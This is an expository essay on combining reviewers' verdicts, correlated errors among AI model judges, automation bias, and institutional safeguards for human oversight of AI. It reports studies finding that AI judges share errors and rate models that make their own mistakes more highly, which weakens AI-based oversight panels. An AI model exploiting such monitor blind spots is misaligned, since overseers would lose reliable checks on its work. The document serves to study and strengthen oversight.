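A majority vote is only one way to combine judgments. Suppose two reviewers err independently, each with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If either may reject an output, a fault gets through only when both miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of faults. They also reject 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of sound outputs. If both must reject it, they catch 49% of faults and reject 1% of sound outputs.

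Now suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to everyone. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, so she catches 87.5% of the visible ones.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate if 20% of faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Two, either may reject | 91% | 19% | 79% |
| Three, any may reject | 97% | 27% | 80% |
| Two, both must reject | 49% | 1% | 61% |
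| Three, majority | 78% | 3% | 77% |

Reviewers who share the blind spot cannot catch more than 80% of faults, however many there are, and each one adds false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are faulty and either of two reviewers can reject an output alone, a second reviewer without the shared blind spot catches 21 more faults and rejects 891 more sound outputs, or about 42 for each extra fault caught. With the shared blind spot, the second reviewer catches only about 9 more faults and rejects about 100 sound outputs for each.

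The either-may-reject rule suits cases where faults do great harm and outputs are easy to redo. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match is such a rule, since either can reject the match. Requiring both to reject suits cases where a wrong rejection is harmful, such as when it blocks a customer's account. It also takes less work, because the second reviewer needs to see only the outputs that the first rejected, about 1,060 of the 10,000. Under the either-may-reject rule, she has to check the 8,940 that the first accepted. Under both rules, the designer should mix in some outputs that the first reviewer decided the other way, so that the second cannot infer the earlier verdict.

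Seeded errors can show how often two reviewers miss the same errors. If each catches 70 of 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss about 9. In the example with invisible faults, both would miss about 21. However, an organisation is unlikely to seed faults that nobody in it can recognise, so the test will tend to understate the overlap.

### Giving better reviewers more weight

Equal votes waste information if some reviewers are much better than others. For a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely beforehand, the best weight for an independent reviewer who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. The better reviewer should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones who all agree.

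An organisation can estimate these probabilities from seeded errors. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them without knowing any right answers, provided that several reviewers judge the same cases. Applied to a review desk, it has four steps:

1. Take the share of reviewers who rejected each output as a first estimate of the probability that it is faulty.
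2. Using these estimates as if they were correct, calculate the base rate and each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is faulty, giving each vote the weight that those rates justify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the odds that an output is faulty start at *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Each rejection multiplies the odds by that reviewer's *d*/*f*, and each acceptance by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is her detection rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. Suppose 20% of outputs are faulty. A reviewer with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% rejects an output, and two colleagues with rates of 60% and 30% accept it. The odds are 0.25 × 18 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 1.5, so the output is probably faulty (60%) although most reviewers accepted it.

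The method suits a large, steady stream of cases and a staff of uneven ability. It handles shared mistakes badly because it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and so treats wide agreement as evidence that the majority is right. If only one reviewer recognises a certain kind of fault, the method counts her correct objections as false alarms and gives her judgments less weight. Deliberately planting known errors among the cases can prevent this for the kinds of fault they cover.

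### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can overturn a mistaken majority. Each person answers the question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, ten reviewers check a chatbot's answer about a welfare benefit. The answer relies on a rule that parliament has just repealed. Seven reviewers have not heard about the repeal, so they accept the answer and expect 90% of the group to do the same. The other three reject it, but expect 70% to accept it because they know the news has not spread. On average, the reviewers predict that 16% will reject the answer, but 30% do. Rejection is therefore "surprisingly popular", and the method selects it.

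In tests that included American state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority did. It works because people who know the correct answer often know the common misconception too, while those who hold the misconception do not expect anyone to disagree. The rule cannot catch a fault that no reviewer recognises, and it can select a minority's wrong answer. If the three dissenters had been wrong and known that their view was unusual, the rule would still have chosen their answer. Predicting colleagues' answers takes extra time, so the rule suits occasional questions on which specialist knowledge is unevenly spread.

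### Discussion in rounds

Unlike voting, discussion lets reviewers share useful facts. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep that benefit without letting senior or talkative people dominate. Experts answer separately and anonymously, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two to four rounds, and the coordinator takes the median or majority answer from the last round.

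Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi groups in 1999. These groups did better than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two.

In Delphi, a minority that can explain a fault may persuade the rest, which is impossible when votes are simply counted. But if most reviewers share a mistake that nobody can refute, the doubters may adopt it when they see how many others hold it. The last round then shows more agreement than the first without any new evidence. The designer should therefore keep the first-round answers and check whether reviewers who changed their minds gave a reason. Because each question takes several rounds, Delphi suits decisions such as whether to release a system, or what counts as a fault, much better than a daily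 queue.

### Pooled medical readings

Doctors provide the best evidence on independent votes, because many of them can read the same scan and later tests can show who was right. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, combined the verdicts of 13 specialists on 300 X-rays of the lower spine and of 14 specialists on 100 magnetic resonance images. Larger groups voting by majority caught more abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found both improvements for mammograms, whether they used a majority, a fixed number of doctors flagging the scan, or weighted votes.

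A related 2016 study by Kurvers and others analyzed more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. A group's combined judgment was more accurate than its best member's only when the doctors were about equally accurate. A hospital with one outstanding radiologist may do better to give her the hard cases than to let two weaker colleagues outvote her.

Pooling judgments also improves accuracy on open-ended questions. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues studied doctors' diagnoses of written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform, in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019). Accuracy rose from 62.5% for individual doctors to 85.6% for groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

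### How far AI models make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer costs much less than another doctor, so organisations now add AI models to human panels or replace the panel with several models. The savings are worth less if the models all fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, and also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own. For example, one of Alibaba's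 Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Meta model 67% of the time, although the Meta model was more accurate.

Later studies suggest that voting among models improves accuracy little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

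Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, so together they were worth 2.2 votes. However many such models the panel included, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, when independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy slightly, to 70.7%, and on other tasks it gained at most 0.8 points.

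Using the same formula, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these tasks. This comparison favours people, because an answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had given it, even if they had all made the same mistake.

The newest models' errors seem to overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, whereas three equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 98%. Part of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on those questions. When Hossain and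 colleagues added such errors to a test of ten weaker models, the correlation hardly changed, but the effect could be larger for judges that make so few mistakes of their own.

The mistakes of weaker models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of these leading models. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 votes. But the mixed panel was less accurate on the same questions than the three best models (91.5% against 93.3%), although it was more accurate on questions about safety (71.3% against 68.0%). A designer therefore has to test a panel's accuracy as well as its variety.

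### Mixed panels of people and AI

People differ from models more than models differ from one another. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each physician and model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on its source's accuracy.

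Mixed groups of physicians and models did better than physicians alone or models alone. Most of the models outperformed the average physician. But when a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a single physician included it 30–38% of the time, and a group of five physicians included it 55–65% of the time. When all five physicians missed it, a model included it only 17–32% of the time.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones miss less, so there may be less for a physician to add. Zöller and colleagues also warn that the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, so the gain in ordinary practice is probably smaller. Open-ended diagnosis also suits pooling, because wrong answers are spread over thousands of possible diseases while right answers match. When reviewers can only accept or reject, all those who are wrong give the same answer. Asking reviewers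 to name the fault they found, instead of only voting, would recover some of this advantage.

For yes-or-no decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person was needed for only 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets studied. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

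The result is less encouraging for overseers who need to catch the AI's errors, because when the AI was wrong, the new procedure was right 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice. When the AI was right, the procedure was right 10 points more often than they were. People who saw the advice mostly kept to their own opinion, which limited the effect of both good and bad advice. The tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI independently.

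The AI was right in 77% of cases, so in every 100 cases the procedure kept about 8 more of its right answers than ordinary advice did and let through about 3 more of its wrong ones. Ordinary advice is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining decisions that people had made separately. A real tie-breaker would know she had been called in because of a disagreement and might act differently.

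### How a second reviewer can add nothing

The medical studies also combined verdicts that doctors had given separately. In an office, reviewers may see each other's verdicts. Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time alone and can see all the earlier verdicts. If the first two agree, a third who disagrees has good reason to follow them, since two opinions count for more than her own. Everyone after her has the same reason to follow, so the later verdicts add no information. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two reviewers are in the same position as the first two. Two reviewers judging independently are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so the group settles on the right answer 84% of the time (0.49 out of 0.49 + 0.09), however many people join. A majority vote of eleven people judging separately would be right 92% of the time.

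The software should therefore hide each verdict until everyone has voted. The same applies to a panel of AI models whose verdicts a person sees before deciding. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people can conform to a visible majority, and that people who pick among several opinions rarely do better than a simple average of those opinions.

Hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another doesn't help if they all use the same AI assistant. Suppose three reviewers and the assistant are each right 70% of the time, and each reviewer follows the assistant in half of the cases, at random. Each reviewer then catches 35% of the assistant's errors. Their majority is right 74% of the time overall but catches only 28% of the assistant's errors, and a majority of five would catch 24%. Adding reviewers lowers the share caught because each reviewer is usually wrong when the assistant is, which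 is Condorcet's reversal again. Showing the assistant's answer to only one of the three would keep the other two votes independent of it.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else will check too. If two people would each catch 70% of faults alone but each catch only 45% when they share the job, together they will catch 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, assuming they miss faults independently. The second reviewer then adds a salary and more false alarms without catching more faults. In a flight simulator study in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people flying alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions.

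An AI partner can have the same effect. In a 2023 experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. Late in the session, when the robot had missed some, those working alone found 4.2 defects on average, while those working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking. An organisation could test for this effect by planting the same errors in two review queues. Reviewers of one queue would know they are the only check, while reviewers of the other would expect a colleague or an AI system to check too.

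## Reducing bias in the individual reviewer

Adding reviewers does little to reduce a bias they all share, so a designer also has to reduce the bias in each of them. The designer can train reviewers or warn them about their own tendencies. The designer can also change the conditions in which they judge, such as what the screen shows, when it shows it, and what they have to write down. Reviewers can apply training to any new kind of case, but it has to work without a reminder and when the AI's answer is already in front of them.

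### Games and videos about bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two short courses on reducing bias, in experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency. Some people watched a 30-minute video that defined three biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies, such as looking for other explanations. Others spent about an hour playing a detective game designed to bring out the same biases, and received feedback on how biased their choices had been, along with practice problems. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and the other covered anchoring and two others.

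Participants took a bias test before the course, right after it and weeks later. The table gives the improvement since the first test as *d*, the average change divided by the spread of individual changes.

| Bias and course | Straight after | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 (8 weeks) |
| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 (8 weeks) |
| Anchoring, game | 0.70 | 0.63 (12 weeks) |
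| Anchoring, video | 0.80 | 0.66 (12 weeks) |

These figures may overstate the effect of the courses. The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of the participants also did not complete the last test.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the detective game also affected a seemingly unrelated decision. In a class exercise modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, business students in Paris had to decide whether a racing team should start a race or withdraw. The prize money is a reason to race, but anyone who compares two charts carefully can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who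 had. This is a drop of 13 percentage points, or just under a fifth in relative terms, although the abstract gives 29%.

The students had chosen their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap remained when the researchers compared only students who had trained within three days before or after the case (48% against 73%). It is less certain how long the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, and this share was not reliably different from that of the recently trained students (56.8%) or the untrained ones. Most of the trained students still chose to race, which was the wrong decision.

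### Doctors trained to use AI

Neither study involved advice from a machine. A closer test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

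NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot. Doctors given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

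Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. The training may still have helped, as untrained doctors might have done worse, but both groups had taken the course, so comparing them could not show this.

Experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

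A reviewer who resists wrong AI advice may still reject right advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the general public did in 9.0%. But both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them much more willing to accept right advice. Cadets also differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

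### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. This is a bias, because the order shouldn't change how much weight they give the AI's answer. A reviewer who records her verdict before seeing the AI's answer doesn't need to notice this bias, because the answer cannot influence a verdict she has already given. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

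The drawback is that people may defend a verdict once they have recorded it. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Asking reviewers for a confidence rating along with their verdict may reduce this problem. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, the ideal reviewer kept her own answer when she was sure and took the AI's when she was guessing. Recording a confidence rating reminds a real reviewer whether she is sure or guessing.

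### Forcing people to think

Buçinca and colleagues also ran an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

Two versions of the screen showed the AI's suggestion immediately, along with an explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other versions used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. One made people decide before they saw the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Some participants worked without AI.

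| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

With cognitive forcing, people declined to follow 52% of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 36%. People without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a simple delay.

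Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected more good suggestions. From the figures in the table, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These estimates are rough because each overall score could be off by several points.

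The participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and had little reason to care about the meals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that such conditions may exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their jobs, and three other studies of this kind found only weak evidence of bias. Professionals may therefore benefit less from forcing, though the mammogram experiment suggests that some could still benefit a lot.

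Researchers have since applied cognitive forcing to other kinds of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests it on the plans that AI writing assistants propose and warns that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

### Why explanations often fail

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations of an AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Designers often expect explanations to help reviewers notice faulty reasoning, but this requires reviewers to make the effort to study each one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression.

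Explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in 2023. Finding a way through a large maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

A bank can apply the same test to its loan software. "Refused because monthly debt payments exceed half of income" is a useful explanation if the payslip and the list of debts are one click away. A bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model is much less useful, because the reviewer cannot check whether the bars are the right length.

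### Asking for the opposite and showing uncertainty

A form can also ask the reviewer to argue against the conclusion she favours. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave mixed evidence about the death penalty to students with strong views on it. Students told to be objective and unbiased became more extreme in their views, as did students given no such instruction. A third group did not become more extreme after being told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had supported the other side.

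A reviewer needs to come up with only one or two counterarguments. In experiments on hindsight bias published in 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking people for ten alternative outcomes backfired. People had trouble thinking of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were unlikely.

Showing the AI's own confidence made no reliable difference in the meal experiment. Ratings from other AI models did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026). All 72 doctors in the trial had received AI training. They saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors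 scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The doctors saw the test result and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers also planted the errors. Other models will often share ChatGPT's genuine errors, so they may detect those less easily than planted ones. The light could then be green for some of the worst advice.

### Revealing evidence in a fixed order

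Forensic laboratories have a related problem, in that seeing a suspect's fingerprint can influence how an examiner reads the print from the crime scene. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners matched a blurred print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had reasoned in a circle, because once they had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find features of it in the blurred one.

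In a small test published in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their conclusion.

Some forensic laboratories now use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features. She then sees the suspect's print, and has to document any change she makes to her first description. A case manager who knows the whole file withholds facts that are irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

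Designers should show reviewers the raw evidence first and the AI's conclusion last. Deciding what to withhold is harder. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know that the suspect confessed, but a radiologist may need to know that the patient fell down the stairs. The designer should ask whether a fact would help the reviewer answer the question correctly, and withhold it if it would only suggest an answer.

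### People tend to dislike the designs that protect them

In the meal experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average differences were small. On a five-point scale, they rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for plain explanations, and the differences in trust and liking could have been due to chance. The pattern was clearer among individuals, as those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong.

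A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction may choose the one on which reviewers miss the most errors. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments, although current AI products are designed for smooth interaction.

Forcing also helped participants more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. In that group, the share who got the whole answer right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

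People may mind effort less if it seems useful. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure borderline students got a fair mark.

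Designers should also make it easy for reviewers to correct the AI's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work.

### Awareness as a legal remedy

Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to notify overseers of the bias, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy. They argue that the law should instead be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

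The experiments support their reading. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched the video improved more at recognising biases than people who played the game. The viewers' scores on a 100-point recognition test rose from 35 to 69, while the players' rose from 36 to 59. But the viewers' own bias fell by only 19%, compared with 46% for the players. Telling the students in the death-penalty study to be unbiased had no effect, and the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice after 20 hours of instruction. None of these studies tested the kind of notice Article 14 might produce. Awareness may still help as part of a course that, like the game, includes practice and feedback.

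The article also places the duty on providers, who control the software and its instructions but not the reviewer's workload, fatigue or training. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly have the same duty for the causes they control. They also warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to reject good advice, which cadets and the public already did too often in the military study.

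Enforcement would also be difficult. One bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased, so a court would probably rely on experts who examine how the oversight worked, for example by checking time stamps. Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. For example, hiring software might invite three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches a provider's rule that it must be at least 80%, but an employer could still reasonably consider the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

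### Redesigning a loan reviewer's screen

Suppose a bank employee reviews a model's recommendations on loan applications. Her screen opens with the word "Refuse" in red and a risk score. Below these are the applicant's name and nationality and a chart of the factors that influenced the model. The applicant's documents are in a separate tab. She can confirm the refusal with one click but has to fill in a form to overrule it. She spends two minutes on each application.

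The table shows a redesigned screen, with invented but plausible times.

| Step | What happens | Extra time per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, without the name, gender, nationality or model's recommendation | 45 seconds, because she now has to read the whole file |
| 2 | She records her decision and how sure she is | 15 seconds |
| 3 | The model's recommendation appears, with links to the documents behind its main reasons | None |
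| 4 | If they disagree, she writes one reason why the model might be wrong and one why she might be, and checks the relevant documents | 90 seconds in a fifth of cases, or 18 on average |
| 5 | She confirms or overrules the recommendation, with one click for either | None |

The bank also has to mix some applications the model would approve into her queue, or she will know the model's answer before she opens the file.

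Withholding nationality from the reviewer addresses a problem seen in the European Commission's experiment, in which professionals overrode a fair model partly to suit their own preferences. An employer's name or a foreign bank account can still reveal the applicant's background. The bank needs to store the withheld details so that someone other than the reviewer can compare refusal rates between groups.

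The new steps increase the time per application from 120 seconds to 198, so in six hours the reviewer can check 109 applications instead of 180. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, she will see about 11 errors a day instead of 18. If her detection rate rises from 36% to 52%, as in the meal experiment, she will catch about 5.7 of them, compared with 6.5 on the old screen. The new screen would therefore reduce the number of errors caught if the bank adds no staff and lets the remaining applications through unchecked.

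With the same staff and a random selection of applications, the redesign is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 53 seconds. The bank could shorten step 4, but step 1 takes the most time, and without it the reviewer has no basis for her own decision. A better solution is to choose her applications by risk instead of at random.

The redesign also lets the bank measure automation bias directly. It can plant wrong recommendations in the queue and count how often a reviewer first made the right decision and then abandoned it for the model's. It can also count how often she kept a wrong decision after seeing a right recommendation, which would be a sign of the opposite bias. Some reviewers will enter any decision in step 2 just to reveal the model's answer. The bank can detect this by checking whether their first decisions on the planted cases are better than guesses.

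## Giving reviewers authority, incentives and accountability

A bank employee who enters any decision just to reveal the model's answer may be careless, or she may have a quota of 180 applications a day, a manager who questions every overruled refusal, and nothing to gain from finding a mistake. A better interface won't change these conditions, because her employer decides what she can stop, what it rewards and who takes the blame when a mistake gets through.

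### Building distrust into the institution

The legal scholar Johann Laux argues that institutions should plan for overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who saw a paradox in how elections, courts and fixed terms of office express distrust of officials but give citizens better grounds for trusting them. Hume's maxim about knaves has a similar purpose. Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies.

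Suppose a city benefits office uses a risk score to flag claims that may be fraudulent. A caseworker reads each flagged claim and decides whether to stop the payments, and an outside auditor later examines a sample of closed cases.

The first principle, justification, requires the office to show that it has good reason to use the score and that its caseworkers can oversee it. The office could test them on a few hundred old claims with known outcomes, some with wrong scores, and publish how many errors they caught. Laux favours such tests but thinks they suit safety better than fairness. The office can count the payments it wrongly stopped, but people will disagree about what makes the pattern of errors fair, and a precise figure can hide that disagreement.

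Periodical mandates limit how long an overseer keeps the role. An auditing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to write a favorable report, so the office would change firms every few years. Each new firm would then have to learn how the score works, and Laux accepts that rotation can reduce competence.

The principle of collective decisions would require the office to have more than one caseworker agree before stopping a payment. This protects against bad motives, because it is harder to corrupt several people than one. Laux thinks two people are usually too few to improve accuracy and would add a third. Two are too few when decisions are made by majority vote, but they can improve accuracy if either caseworker alone can keep the payments going.

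"Limited competence" here means limited legal powers. The unit that runs the score should not also hear appeals against it, and the auditor might be able to suspend the score but not redesign it. Laux wants several auditing bodies with similar technical ability so that they can check one another, though a small city may struggle to find even one.

Justiciability means that a claimant who loses her payments can appeal or go to court, and accountability means that somebody answers for a negligent review. She can use these rights only if she knows that the office used a score and what the caseworker did with it.

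Laux therefore also asks for transparency about the oversight itself. The office would publish its test results and disclose how caseworkers review claims, including whether they use AI. It would also have to show that a person really reviews the claims, because organisations have a reason to make automated decisions look as if a person made them.

Laux expects all six principles to help against bad incentives where they apply, but is less sure that they improve competence. The office could follow them all and still give its caseworkers only three minutes per claim. Tests done under the principle of justification would reveal this problem if caseworkers had the same three minutes per claim in the tests.

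### Proving that people can oversee the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes making that proof a condition of using the system. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise flawed systems without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. If the score flags honest claimants, the benefits office can reply that a caseworker makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that it only sells advice.

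Human oversight can reassure people whether or not the overseers are good at the job. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because judges remain free to disregard it. The court required a written warning about the score's limits, but no proof that judges who read the warning can recognise a bad score. In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki found that people trusted an AI system more when told that humans remained involved in its decisions.

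Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, if necessary by running experiments with its own staff. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Defenders of case-by-case review reply that no rule covers every situation. A claimant's income may double for one month because her employer has paid overdue wages. A caseworker who reads the employer's letter will understand this, even if nobody thought of it when designing the score.

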